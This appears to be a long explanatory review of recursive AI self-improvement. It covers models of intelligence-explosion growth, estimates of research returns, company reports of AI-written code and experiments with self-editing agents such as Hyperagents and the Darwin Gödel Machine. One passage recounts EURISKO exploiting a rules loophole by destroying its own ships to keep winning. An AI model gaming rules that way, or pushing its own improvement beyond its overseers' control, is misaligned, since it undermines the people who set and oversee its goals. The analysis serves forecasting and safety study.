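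The scaffold loop may already be so fast that its minimum cycle time hardly matters, but according to Ord it covers only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. If an agent with a fixed model keeps redesigning its own scaffold, he expects some improvement but thinks it "very unlikely to take off towards infinity". In the theorem's terms, the cycles are short but the total gain is finite. This is a judgement about what scaffolds can do, not a result of the mathematics, so it needs testing in experiments with such agents. It fits the earlier observation that a frozen model leaves much of the meta level protected.

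Faster thinking can't remove the wait for training, just as it can't remove the wait for experiments. To shorten training, an AI would need a faster training method, more chips or a smaller model. Laboratories could train smaller models to shorten the cycle, but each cycle might then bring a smaller gain. The minimum cycle time is therefore partly a choice, and the shortest possible cycle may not give the fastest progress.

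### Ceilings on capability

Growth may also slow down because capability approaches a maximum. The standard way to model this is to subtract a term that starts out tiny and becomes important later:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling. If K is 1,000, growth is 1% slower than exponential when A is 10, 10% slower when A is 100, and 50% slower when A is 500. It stops at 1,000. A system that starts at A = 1 with k = 0.1 per month reaches 500 after about 69 months, by which time an exponential would have reached about 1,000. For most of that time, someone watching the system would have little reason to suspect a ceiling. Ord suggests using a similar correction for super-exponential growth.

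An intelligence explosion might stop much earlier than the limits of intelligence itself, although it is often assumed to continue until it reaches them. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network far worse than the best program. Training data may contain too little information about some subjects, particularly knowledge that people find hard to put into words. The system might also become so large and complicated that further changes do more harm than good. Two intelligence explosions that began with different kinds of AI could therefore end at different levels. Even at the limits of intelligence, Ord notes, a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it could not reliably predict chaotic systems.

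### The four phases

With both kinds of limit in place, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially at their pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so the cycles get shorter. The growth rate keeps rising, which makes growth super-exponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length. Growth becomes exponential again, but at the speed of machines.
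4. Capability approaches its ceiling, and growth slows and stops.

Suppose each cycle doubles capability and takes 12 months while people do all the research. The first cycle to which AI contributes also takes 12 months, but each later cycle takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. From the start of AI's contribution, the system completes 24 cycles in a little over nine years before it reaches the minimum. Its capability has then risen about 17 million-fold and continues to grow 4,096-fold a year. Without a minimum, capability would have become infinite less than ten months later.

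The third phase might never happen. If the ceiling in this example were only about 1,000 times the starting level, capability would approach it after roughly six and a half years, while the cycles were still getting shorter. Growth would accelerate and then slow down, with no steady stretch in between. Ord says the phases are distinct only if the generation time reaches its limit before capability does, but nobody knows which would come first.

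The third phase also depends on each cycle multiplying capability by the same factor, an assumption Ord calls "quite plausible". If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once the cycles stopped shrinking. If an AI that can rewrite its own search procedure found larger percentage gains each time, growth would stay super-exponential even with a fixed cycle time, as in the example where capability was multiplied by 2, 4, 16 and 256. A minimum cycle time rules out singular growth in all these cases, but it makes growth exponential again only if the percentage gain per cycle stops rising. Whether it stops rising depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

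### How the answer depends on the measure

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) listed the choice of scale among the problems with predicting a singularity. That choice can hide super-exponential growth just as it can hide exponential growth. In the first table, the system whose capability squares every year goes from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. On a scale that counts doublings from A = 1, the same levels are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth. Taking the logarithm again makes the growth linear.

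Singular growth, by contrast, is still singular when capability is measured by its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can rise without limit unless the other does too, and the theorem's conclusion is the same for all similar measures. But their curves may look very different before the singularity. If A = 1/(1 − t), with t in years, capability and its natural logarithm both become infinite at the end of the year. A millionth of a year before then, or about half a minute, capability is a million and its logarithm is only 13.8.

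Some measures are not similar in this sense. The research organisation METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI can complete half the time. Ord warns that an infinite horizon would show only that the AI could do the kinds of task METR tests with perfect reliability at any length. The AI might still learn inefficiently from new experience or lack creativity. He compares the infinite horizon to an infinity in early equations for the edge of a black hole, which turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

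Ord concludes that efficiency, a common measure in models of self-improvement, could in principle become infinite without the AI being better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. With unlimited computing power, an AI might solve every such problem and still be mediocre at work that nobody can reliably score. The evaluator in a self-editing system could limit progress in the same way, because the system can only select for qualities that the evaluator detects.

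### Can measurements reveal an explosion in progress?

Ord argues that measuring AI's returns cannot show in general whether it is heading for an explosion, because the blow-up condition depends on the whole curve, including the part that nobody has reached yet. Such a test would check how much faster research goes when capability doubles. It would work for the power equation, where an exponent r above 1 means an explosion.

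Suppose two systems start at a capability of A = 1 and follow dA/dt = 0.1A², with time in months. Both reach 100 after 9.9 months. The first then keeps following the equation, while the second improves at a constant speed. Three days later, at month 10, the first system's capability is infinite and the second's is 200. No measurement of their earlier growth could have told them apart. Growth that looks limited can also speed up later. A system that follows dA/dt = 0.1A^(1/2) takes 15 years to go from 1 to 100, which looks like a clear case of diminishing returns. If its speed then began to rise with the square of its capability, its capability would become infinite a little over eight years later.

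Even if the exponent r never changed, it would be hard to measure precisely enough to tell whether a value near 1 was above or below it. With k = 0.1 per month, a system with r = 0.99 reaches 339 times its starting level after five years, and one with r = 1.01 reaches 487 times. Only the second will eventually become infinite, but existing measures of AI capability are rough, and researchers could easily mistake one system for the other.

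Ord would still count r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and r below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how r is changing, and at how far and how fast the generation time could fall. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training phase and for later training on problems with checkable answers. This seems a good idea, since time is much easier to measure than intelligence. These measurements could also warn of rapid gains in capability, even though they can't predict whether growth will become infinite. Both systems in the first example became 100 times as capable in under ten months, which would matter a great deal whatever happened next.

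### A tenfold speedup could be dangerous by itself

Ord stresses that ruling out singular growth does not make self-improvement safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year. He worries that safety research, deliberation within companies and society's ability to respond would not speed up as much. Each new model could also be a much bigger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

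An intelligence explosion doesn't require a mathematical infinity either. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which is critical of the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some quantity, here the general intelligence of AI systems, will grow at an accelerating rate and that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. Growth could fit that description and remain finite at every date, so Ord's theorem is not an argument against the hypothesis.

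In Solomonoff's model, ten doublings take 240 months without feedback and just under 48 months with it. An immediate tenfold speedup without feedback would cut them to 24 months, about half the time needed with feedback. At that rate, the twentieth doubling, a millionfold gain, would be complete in month 48, just as the version with feedback became infinite.

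## Do improvements get harder faster than the improver gets better?

Each improvement to an AI makes it a better researcher, but also uses up one of the easier ideas. A sudden takeoff requires the first effect to remain much stronger than the second. If the second keeps pace, growth is gradual. On the middle view, the first effect is stronger for a while and then becomes weaker than the second. Economists have long studied the same two effects in human research, and their model determines which is stronger by comparing two numbers.

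### The research model

The models of copied AI researchers in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed for human research in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is research labour and δ is a constant. A lower λ means researchers duplicate more of one another's work, and a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls to a tenth of its initial value by the time the technology is a hundred times better.

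In human research, improvements seem to get harder to find over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors that steady progress has required more and more research effort.

When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, labour grows in proportion to A, so the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ through the extra labour and divides it by 2^β because ideas get harder to find. Growth therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β, which makes the exponent greater than 1.

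If this exponent is p, the time A takes to rise a thousandfold is (1 − 1000^(1−p))/(p − 1), or ln(1000) when p is 1. The unit is the time A would take to double if it kept its initial absolute speed, which is ten months for software that starts out improving by 10% a month. The table uses β = 0.5 throughout.

| Who does the research | λ | Exponent | Change in growth rate per doubling of A | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
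|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.6 | 1.1 | +7% | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| AI | 0.5 | 1 | None | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| AI | 0.3 | 0.8 | −13% | 14.9 | 74 |
| A constant human staff | Any | 0.5 | −29% | 61 | about 2,000 |

Crossing the threshold does not by itself cause a sudden speedup. Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.1 shortens the time to a thousandfold gain from 6.9 units to 5.0, although only the second system would ever reach infinity. Feedback below the threshold can make a bigger difference. With λ = 0.3, the AI's growth keeps slowing, but it still reaches the thousandfold gain in about a quarter of the time a constant human staff would need.

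### How much work each doubling takes

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) applies this reasoning to a software intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress from better algorithms alone, with hardware held fixed. In its example, one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs.

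Suppose that each doubling of efficiency requires three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months, and the third takes 18 papers, which four AIs write in four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. The dividing line is exactly twice as many papers, where each doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

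Eth and Davidson use r for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which corresponds to the ratio λ/β in Jones's model. The exponent in the growth equation is also often called r, but it is a different quantity. Both have a threshold of 1, but they differ everywhere else. With λ = 0.5, a ratio of 1.4 gives an exponent of only 1.14, and a ratio of 4 gives 1.375. The exponent can't reach 2 in this model, since λ is at most 1 and β is positive.

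### Estimates of the returns to software research

The ratio is easier to estimate than λ and β separately. When growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every nine months and effort doubles every 18 months, the ratio is 2. Eth and Davidson take most of their estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI.

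| Field | Central estimate of the ratio |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Use of training data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate in the last row is very rough. It compares a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems with growth of about 7% a year in the numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates. The computer vision estimate comes from a fuller analysis and is closer to modern AI, but it uses the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort. It also measures the cost of training a system, whereas the feedback in the model comes from the cost of running one.

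Eth and Davidson adjust these numbers upwards. They think the ratio might double because better training methods combine with better scaffolds and faster ways of running a model. It might double again because software research also gives AI new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. The adjustments are judgements about what the data leave out, so the evidence for a ratio well above 1 is much weaker than the evidence for a ratio near 1.

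Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI are more cautious in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models put substantial probability on a ratio above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1. They warn that their measures of research effort and its results are "very imperfect".

These studies are not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden (2025) say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that their model and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates. An error in those estimates would affect both models.

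The ratio must also fall eventually, because a fixed amount of hardware can support only so much capability. Eth and Davidson doubt that the first AI able to do all AI research will be close to that limit. They expect its training to use far more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. This is a good reason to expect room for improvement, but it doesn't show how much research each further improvement would take.

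AI can improve more than software, so a ratio below 1 for software would not settle the question either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere are enough. With bottlenecks, this result holds only if automation of the remaining tasks advances quickly.

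### Do experiments need ever more computing power?

All the historical estimates come from years when researchers had more and more chips, so some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from larger and more numerous experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million AI researchers would have to share the computing power available for experiments.

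The effect on the exponent could be large. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and labour and experiments contribute equally to research.

| What happens to experiments | Exponent | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| They grow in step with AI labour | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| They stay fixed, but extra labour still helps | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| They stay fixed, and extra labour is useless without them | 0.6 | 37 |

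Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If an AI becomes twice as efficient to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of the same kind, which would keep the process in the first row. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also find bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, or work on prompts and scaffolds, which need little computing power.

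These replies are persuasive only if small experiments reveal what works at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that they often don't. One study they cite found that improvements in the main training phase cut the computing needed by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but by only 1.5 for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, T is the computing power used for training, and capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 has no effect unless T also increases.

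The same data has another explanation. Because chips were becoming more plentiful, researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that suited large models. With a fixed number of chips, they might have found different ones. But Eth and Davidson also see a danger that each increase in scale may have offered new easy discoveries, which would no longer appear if hardware were fixed. Their best guess for the ratio in that case is lower, between 0.5 and 2.

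That range covers nearly every position in the debate. With λ = 0.5, a thousandfold gain takes 3.3 units of time at a ratio of 2 and 61 at a ratio of 0.5. Whitfill and Wu tried to narrow the uncertainty by studying how the mix of labour and computing power changes with their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

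### How strong is the loop today?

So far the model has assumed that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the work. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is the same ratio as before. They put it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
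2. The extra research effort that a more capable model provides.
3. The extra capability that more efficient software provides. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. The paper has almost no direct data on the second quantity, so it calculates how large that quantity would have to be. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

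Cunningham and colleagues compare this with experience since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Studies at the time had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers surveyed about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the software's efficiency would increase research effort by about 47%, but research effort would have to double for the loop to sustain itself. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for that, though it seems to be getting stronger.

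The fourfold figure is self-reported, and they think it is very likely too high. It also describes people's productivity, and research requires more than people's labour. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point.

Other errors could run the opposite way. The 9% is an average, and the gains probably came mostly from recent models. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the return over those points was 19%, well above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because one estimate is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% per point, below even the 9% average. But AI's contribution to research effort has recently grown very fast, which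 lowers the return to research again.

Their formulas allow a second check. Older data suggest that one more point on the index is worth as much to research as 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. In that case, the loop could sustain itself only if at least half of all research spending went to running AI researchers. No laboratory publishes this share, but the authors think it is still low. Both calculations therefore suggest that the loop is below the threshold today, but neither is precise enough to show how far below. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

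### What the companies report

Most of the recent evidence comes from companies describing their own work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic wrote that Claude now produces 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart of what the company's median researcher spends on coding agents. The table adds figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

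| Measure | Reported change | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | Under 5% to 80% | Anthropic, about itself |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic, about itself |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for models of 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview | Anthropic, about its own model |
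| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models | 100 times as large after six months | OpenAI, about itself |
| Daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's median researcher | Near zero in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI, about itself |

The last two rows measure research inputs rather than output. They show that OpenAI finds agents worth paying for, but a hundredfold increase from a tiny share might still be a small share. The coding figures measure output, but only for one step of research. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time, doing it eight times as fast makes the research about 1.5 times as fast. The comparison of research decisions is the most relevant to the question, because choosing better experiments could make every later step more productive, but a rise from 50% to 64% doesn't show how much research time the better choices save.

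The results of an outside test are less impressive. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder, in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* (2026), reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. Contributors said most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version that people had already optimized heavily. That sum would have paid for roughly a 4% speedup by people, and The Decoder says the agents have contributed little so far.

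Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent of this kind to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that reaches only the lower branches can fill many baskets on its first day, but the picking rate then falls back to what people can manage. Strong early gains from AI agents are therefore weak evidence about the exponent. Better evidence would come from measuring whether each new model reaches higher branches than the last, and by how much.

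### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress are different things

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold for a whole research organisation, including its staff, chips and procedures. He divides the gain in research productivity from a small improvement by the increase in difficulty that comes with it, counting only the part of the gain that survives testing and reaches the next system. If the result is above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next.

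In his simplest model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing this number. Speed alone therefore doesn't show whether a loop is self-sustaining. An organisation could progress quickly with a number of 0.5, while one that had just passed 1 might progress at an ordinary pace. Amplification also has a maximum speed, which depends on the generation time. With a number of 1.2 and a generation time of six months, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 44% a year, however many researchers there are.

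Burtsev also shows that looking at only one laboratory can be misleading. Suppose two laboratories each have a number of 0.7 by themselves, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a number of 1.1. This fits Hanson's picture of many groups copying one another, but growth would accelerate across the industry.

An acceleration that sustains itself at first may still stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, making one ten times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and improving that process alone can at most double the efficiency of the whole. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less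 with new designs. During such a spurt, measurements could put a loop well above the threshold shortly before it fell below it.

### What these figures cannot show about a self-editing system

The estimates of λ and β come from human researchers, who grew in number while their brains stayed the same. The model treats AI the same way, adding copies of a researcher with fixed ability. But a system that rewrote its own improvement procedure might find ideas that its earlier version would have missed. If every doubling of A also made each AI researcher 15% more productive, the exponent would rise by 0.2, from 0.8 to the threshold. Nothing in the historical data shows whether such gains are available.

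Company-wide figures have the opposite problem, because they combine too many changes. Anthropic's engineers may be more productive because a newly trained model is better, because they run more copies of it, or because they have learned to use it well. None of these requires a model to have edited the process that improves it. Conversely, a program that handled only 1% of the research could become much better at improving itself without visibly affecting the company's output. To measure the effect of self-editing, experimenters would have to give the original and edited programs the same new problems and the same budget, and compare how quickly each finds further improvements.

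## Does an editable improvement procedure speed up improvement?

In 2026, several teams ran experiments close to this comparison. They built agents that can rewrite the instructions and code they use for making improvements, and tested whether the rewritten versions improve other agents faster than the originals. The results suggest that an agent can become better at improving agents, but they do not suggest that its rate of improvement keeps rising. The idea of an editable improver is much older, and the first famous attempt to build one had no controlled comparison.

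### EURISKO

Lenat's EURISKO grew out of his Automated Mathematician (AM), which made small changes to code that represented mathematical concepts. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, AM started from set theory and rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers. But it eventually stopped making discoveries. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributed this to its inability to find new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. He therefore designed EURISKO to search for heuristics the same way it searched for anything else.

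EURISKO stored each concept as a record with labelled slots. The journalist George Johnson describes the record for an energy gun in a war game, which listed the gun as both an offensive and a defensive weapon. Heuristics had records too, so one heuristic could change another's slots as easily as it could change the gun's.

Lenat tried the program in eight areas, including set theory, chip design and the search for heuristics that help find heuristics. Its best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of spaceships. EURISKO's fleets won the national tournament two years in a row, although the organizers changed the rules in between. In the second year, the program found the rules let it destroy its own ships, so it could keep much the same strategy.

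It is hard to tell how much of this success came from self-editing. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg write that Lenat ran the program overnight and checked it each morning, sometimes removing errors and unpromising heuristics or adding new ones. There was also no version of EURISKO with fixed heuristics to compare it with, so the tournament wins can't show how much the self-editing added.

People also disagree about why EURISKO stalled. Yudkowsky thinks its edits were too blind, while Schmidhuber stressed its dependence on a human judge. Lenat seems to have thought it lacked general knowledge, since he originally meant his next project, an enormous database of facts called Cyc, to supply it. Language models now provide general knowledge and a good source of ideas for edits, so if EURISKO stalled for lack of either, a modern version should get further. But language models don't automatically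 provide a reliable judge.

Lenat kept his source code private, which made these explanations difficult to test. After he died in 2023, people found the code in public archives from Stanford, and by 2024 someone had EURISKO code running again. A proper replication is now possible, but it would also have to account for the corrections Lenat made each morning, which are not part of the code.

### From the Self-Taught Optimizer to the Darwin Gödel Machine

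The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2024, starts with a short program called an improver. The improver uses a language model to rewrite other programs so that they score higher on a given measure, and then receives its own code as input. It can therefore edit its whole procedure, but the model's weights and the measure stay fixed. *Dalek* (2026), which proposes a different design for self-modifying agents, reports that the Self-Taught Optimizer's average performance rose from one iteration to the next with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. Whether self-editing helped therefore depended on the model, which the improver could not edit.

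Gödel Agent, from 2025, can rewrite its own code while it runs, including the code that does the rewriting. It takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but doesn't have to prove that a change is an improvement. Here too, the model and the feedback from tasks stay fixed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), also from 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. It repeatedly picks one, lets it edit a copy of its own code, tests the copy on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works. But a hand-written step sets the goal of each edit. In this step, a model reads the agent's code and the record of a task it attempted, then writes a bug report proposing one improvement. The agents can't change this step, the tests, the model or the rule for choosing which agent to edit next.

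This arrangement works well for programming because the tests and the self-editing require the same skill. An agent that becomes a better programmer should also write better edits to itself. An agent whose task was to write poetry would not benefit in this way, since improving at poetry would not make it better at editing its own code.

### How Hyperagents works

*HYPERAGENTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the DGM's hand-written step. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which solves tasks, with a meta agent, which rewrites agents. The meta agent can edit both parts, so it can change how it makes later edits.

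A run begins with one very simple hyperagent. Its task agent asks the model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It can see earlier test results and how many iterations remain. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. The system picks parents from the archive.
2. Each parent's meta agent edits a copy of the whole program.
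3. The system tests the copy on a few tasks, and on the full training set if it does well enough.
4. It adds every working copy to the archive, even if the copy scores lower than its parent.

The rule for picking parents favours agents that score well and have few offspring. An agent with score a and n working offspring has a weight of

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where m is the average score of the three best agents. If m is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.6 and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5. After nine offspring its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of an untried agent that scores only 0.3. The search therefore keeps returning to mediocre agents, and many of the best agents in the experiments had ancestors that scored worse than others in the archive.

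The main experiment ran each method five times for 100 iterations, and each run of Hyperagents used roughly 84 million tokens (fragments of text). Zhang and colleagues report the median of the five runs with a 95% interval. With so few runs, this interval extends from the worst run to the best.

### Editable against fixed meta agents

The agents worked on two kinds of task at once. They predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, and they wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns. During the run, the agents wrote rewards for walking forwards, but the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. It does this best by jumping, which a reward for walking doesn't teach.

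One version of the system always used the original meta agent, to isolate the effect of self-editing. This version could still produce and archive new task agents, but the way it produced them never changed.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents, editable meta agent | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| Hyperagents, fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
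| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |
| DGM, original | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.510) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.090) |
| DGM, customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

On both tasks, the worst run with an editable meta agent beat the best run with a fixed one. Without the archive, however, each new agent replaced the last, so a bad edit could ruin a run, and an editable meta agent typically did no better than a fixed one.

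The edited meta agents had gained sensible ways to organize research that were not in the original one-line instruction. Some logged scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising. Others kept notes on which changes had worked, planned bolder changes when many iterations remained, or checked for one-sided answers. One such check found that the task agent was accepting 99% of papers and judging only 49% correctly. After a correction, its accuracy rose to 63%.

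The gap in paper review is much less impressive than it looks, though. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it did not give its answers in the required format. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that part of the early improvement was learning the format. Bad judgement would not explain the zero, since accepting nearly every paper already scores about 50%. Measured from that baseline, the editable version gained about 21 percentage points. The fixed meta agent mostly failed to solve the format problem in 100 iterations, which shows that it was a poor improver but is weak evidence of how the two versions would compare on harder problems.

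The format problem may also have affected the robot results. If an agent failed the short initial test on either task, the system gave it zero for all the remaining tests on both. A fixed meta agent that kept producing unreadable paper reviews would have had trouble identifying its best robot designers. But its robot score of 0.213 was well above the starting level, so this comparison is at least between two working systems.

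The fixed meta agent was also a weak baseline, since Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made it simple. The customized DGM is a fairer test of what a person can do with a fixed instruction step. Hyperagents scored higher than the customized DGM on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. If their test compares five pairs of runs, it can find a significant difference only when the same method scores higher in every pair, so it could easily miss a moderate advantage. The experiment shows that self-editing can replace some human design work, but not whether it does that work better than a person.

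On programming tasks, where the DGM's hand-written step suits the problem, making that step editable brought no visible benefit. Over 80 iterations, Hyperagents' score on the training problems rose from 0.140 to 0.340, while the DGM's had risen from 0.140 to 0.380. On the full set of problems, Hyperagents scored 0.267 and the DGM scored 0.307.

### Does a better improver work on new problems?

A high final score could come from a good meta agent or from a task agent that had accumulated useful knowledge about papers and robots. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues moved evolved hyperagents to the new task of grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations, and measured how much better the best one performed than the starting task agent.

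The researchers chose one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, preferring those whose descendants had improved most within a few generations. As a further check, they transferred only the task agent or only the meta agent and used the original version of the other.

| Transferred part | Gain in each run | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
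| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

This is the paper's best evidence that the improver itself had improved. The transferred meta agent produced a large gain in every run, even when it started from the original task agent, so nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the customized DGM gained nothing on the new task, although they had done almost as well as hyperagents on the old ones. An editable meta agent may therefore help more with finding methods that work across tasks than with raising scores on a task people have already prepared for.

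In this test too, the original task agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. A meta agent that had learned to check the format while working on paper reviews could make a large gain on mathematics just by fixing this problem, because the model can already grade proofs to some extent. This would be a real but narrow improvement in the meta agent.

A separate experiment avoided the problem by starting from a good human-designed grader, which scored 0.670 on the test problems. After 200 iterations with a transferred meta agent, the score was 0.700. On the full collection of problems, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, but the average size of the grading errors barely changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175. The system can evidently improve a grader that already works, but the test gain of 0.030 is far smaller than 0.630. The experiment had no comparison with the original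 meta agent, so we can't tell how much the transferred one contributed.

Another test compared complete runs in which the meta agent could keep editing itself. After 200 iterations on mathematics, runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that started from the original agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The transferred agents improved faster at first, but most of their lead had disappeared by the end. They had reached 0.630 after only 50 iterations with their meta agents frozen, so another 150 iterations and an editable meta agent seem to have added almost nothing.

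Zhang and colleagues report that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may be responsible. This is plausible, because a system can't learn much more from 100 training problems once it has found the main patterns in them. The frozen model is another possible cause. The result fits Ord's expectation that redesigning a scaffold will bring some improvement but not unlimited growth. Zhang and colleagues state that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

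They also measure progress per iteration, not per unit of computing or time. An edited agent may call the model more often within each iteration, up to a time limit, so its faster progress per iteration could partly come from doing more work. To show that an editable procedure improves agents more efficiently, an experiment would have to give the editable and fixed versions the same amount of computing.

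### Letting the agents choose their parents

The main experiments used a fixed rule for picking parents, which left an important part of the meta level protected. In five runs described in an appendix, the agents could edit this rule too. These runs started with random selection, and the newest agent always determined how to choose the next parents.

| Rule for picking parents | Average score on both tasks |
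|---|---|
| Always random | 0.428 (0.407 to 0.432) |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 (0.387 to 0.512) |
| Hand-written rule | 0.532 (0.384 to 0.586) |

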